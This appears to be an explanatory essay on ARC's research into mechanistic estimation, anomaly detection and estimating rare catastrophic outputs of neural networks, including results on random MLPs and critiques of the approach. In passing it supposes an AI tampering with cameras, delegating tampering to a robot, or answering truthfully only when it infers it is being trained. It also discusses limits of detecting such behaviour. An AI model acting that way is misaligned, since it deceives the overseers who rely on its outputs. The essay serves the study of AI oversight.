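If facts about the data can be separated from facts about the computation, an engineer could update the first after a distribution shift without redoing the second. Suppose someone has worked out from a network's weights that it fails whenever a certain measurement in the input is above 5. The measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 10,000 samples put its mean at 0, give or take 0.01. The chance of failure is then about 3 in 10 million, although a test on those 10,000 samples would almost certainly show no failures. If the mean moves to 1 after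 deployment, the engineer can calculate, without studying the network again, that the chance rises to about 3 in 100,000, roughly 110 times higher.

The weak point of this toy case is its assumption of a bell curve. Ten thousand samples determine the curve's mean well, but they provide very little evidence about whether values above 5 are as rare as the curve implies. Winer discusses a similar case, with a known variance and an unknown mean, and agrees that some such assumption about the inputs is probably necessary.

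### Competing with random sampling

ARC used to picture a single estimator G(X | π), a program that takes a quantity X and an explanation π and returns a best guess for X. It now pictures a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. The explanation contains only the structure that training has put into the network, and the estimator can work out unstructured details by using more computation.

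ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs to illustrate what belongs in the explanation and what should be left to the estimator. A quick argument gives an estimate that the circuit answers "yes" half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose that only the first ten inputs affect the answer, and that by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give "yes". The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, but not the 49%, which has no reason behind it. The estimator can find that figure by checking all 1,024 combinations. If it has only enough compute to check 512, it can estimate the figure by counting half of the rest as "yes".

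This removes the need to decide in advance which facts deserve an explanation, at least for the computation. It also gives ARC a standard to measure itself against, the matching sampling principle. For every network there should be an explanation, not much larger than the network, with which a mechanistic estimator does at least as well as N random samples:

running time ≤ constant × N × (time to run the network once)

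average squared error ≤ (1/N) × (variance of the network's output)

An explanation could meet this standard just by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC fixes the explanation before choosing a question about the network at random. The explanation would then have to contain the answer to every question that might be chosen, which would take too much space.

ARC aims to match sampling in the worst case, but expects to do much better on trained networks, because they have a great deal of structure that sampling doesn't use. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸. But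 if the conditions actually always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

These estimates are useful only if someone can find the explanations. ARC hopes to build each one during training, updating it whenever the weights change. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier statement of ARC's plan, called it plausible that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding and running the network, but offered no proof. In ARC's view, doubling the cost of training would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The plan assumes that ARC can observe training from the start. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might only be doing further training on a model it built years ago, and he thought ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new one.

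### Right answers for unusual reasons

ARC has hoped to use explanations to notice when a network produces its usual output for an unusual reason, a task it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. In ARC's example, a model that predicts what a camera will show may predict a human face because a person is standing in front of the camera. It may also make the same prediction because someone is about to tamper with the camera and make it show a picture of a face.

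The test would first find an explanation for the network's low average loss on the training data, then use only that explanation to estimate the loss on each new input. If the network does well on an input with a low estimate, the explanation is enough to account for its success. If it does well despite a high estimate, something else must be responsible, and the test raises an alarm.

This could catch failures that don't show up in the output, which none of the accuracy predictors for image classifiers could do. But it detects changes in the reason for an output, so it would miss a bad reason that the model has always relied on. If a classifier has always recognised cows by the grass, the method would not flag another cow on grass.

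False alarms are the main objection. New situations bring new reasons, most of them harmless, such as when a mirror reflects a face into the camera. If one honest input in a thousand set off the alarm, and one input in a million involved tampering, there would be about a thousand false alarms for every real one. An ARC researcher replying to Matolcsi in 2025 said false alarms were among the objections that worried him most.

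Matolcsi recalls in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that he struggled to answer outsiders' basic questions even while he worked at ARC. He couldn't tell them what it means for an argument to have explained a behaviour. When they asked what would happen if the AI built a robot to tamper with the cameras, he replied that explanations should carry over to actions the AI delegates, but he couldn't say what that meant. Winer reports that nobody has yet turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it has mostly been deprioritised.

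### Very rare outputs

ARC's more developed proposal is to estimate how often a model does something catastrophic. It assumes a detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, such as a group of AI models that examines each output at length. Engineers would search for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, then train the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. Both steps require an estimate of a very small probability, and sampling can't provide one if no sample contains a catastrophe.

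Matolcsi objects that noise may obscure small estimates, and the formula for the matching sampling principle shows how this can happen. For an event with a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of p/N. With a probability of one in a billion and a million samples, the allowed error is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or thirty times the probability. A program that always answered "zero" would be well within that limit. An estimator could therefore match sampling and still be useless for estimating the risk of catastrophes, so ARC's plan needs the larger gains it expects from structure.

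Christiano expects explanations to help with distribution shift in general. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that someone who understood why a model's predictions are good in training could predict when they will get worse. For example, they could get worse after training if the model gives true answers only when it infers that it is being trained.

### Results on small networks

So far ARC has beaten sampling mainly on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of stacked layers, when the weights are random and the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

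The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. Take a single neuron that multiplies its input by 2 and then replaces negative results with zero. If the input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the doubled value has a standard deviation of 2, and a standard formula gives the neuron's average output as 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. For a whole layer, the method also tracks variances, covariances and some higher-order relations between neurons, using quantities called cumulants, which are closely related to moments. It then uses these cumulants in the calculation for the next layer.

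For a given accuracy, the method's running time grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the time for sampling grows with the width squared. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

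The advantage was greater for rare outputs. The method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples would take. Sampling can't do this, because an event that rare would usually not occur even once in N samples. ARC also successfully trained a small network to imitate another using these estimates instead of examples, though the results were no better than with ordinary training.

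This is solid evidence that calculation can replace sampling when there is no learned structure. Trained networks are harder, and they are the case that matters. The method assumes that the distribution of activations stays close to a bell curve and that simple relations between neurons matter most. Training can make particular higher-order relations important, and the method would then need an explanation that identifies them. ARC's 2025 report described substantial progress, but no full solution, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained. ARC has since announced a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

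According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a network's internals also beat naive sampling in earlier work on real language models, but ARC then moved to simpler networks and more theory.

None of these results tests whether facts about the data can be separated from facts about the computation, because ARC chose the input distribution itself. Winer acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on real data. He thinks handling it was once a problem nobody knew how to approach and is now a set of bounded technical questions that nobody has got around to. The 2026 reply also treats work on real data as a later step, which ARC could test fairly quickly after learning to explain networks in purely computational settings.

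Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which include handling real data, before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. In 2025, Matolcsi put the chance close to zero, and he feared that working on purely computational tasks would avoid the problems that worried him most. But he said he would have hope even for real data if a single method could explain several networks trained on different computational tasks.
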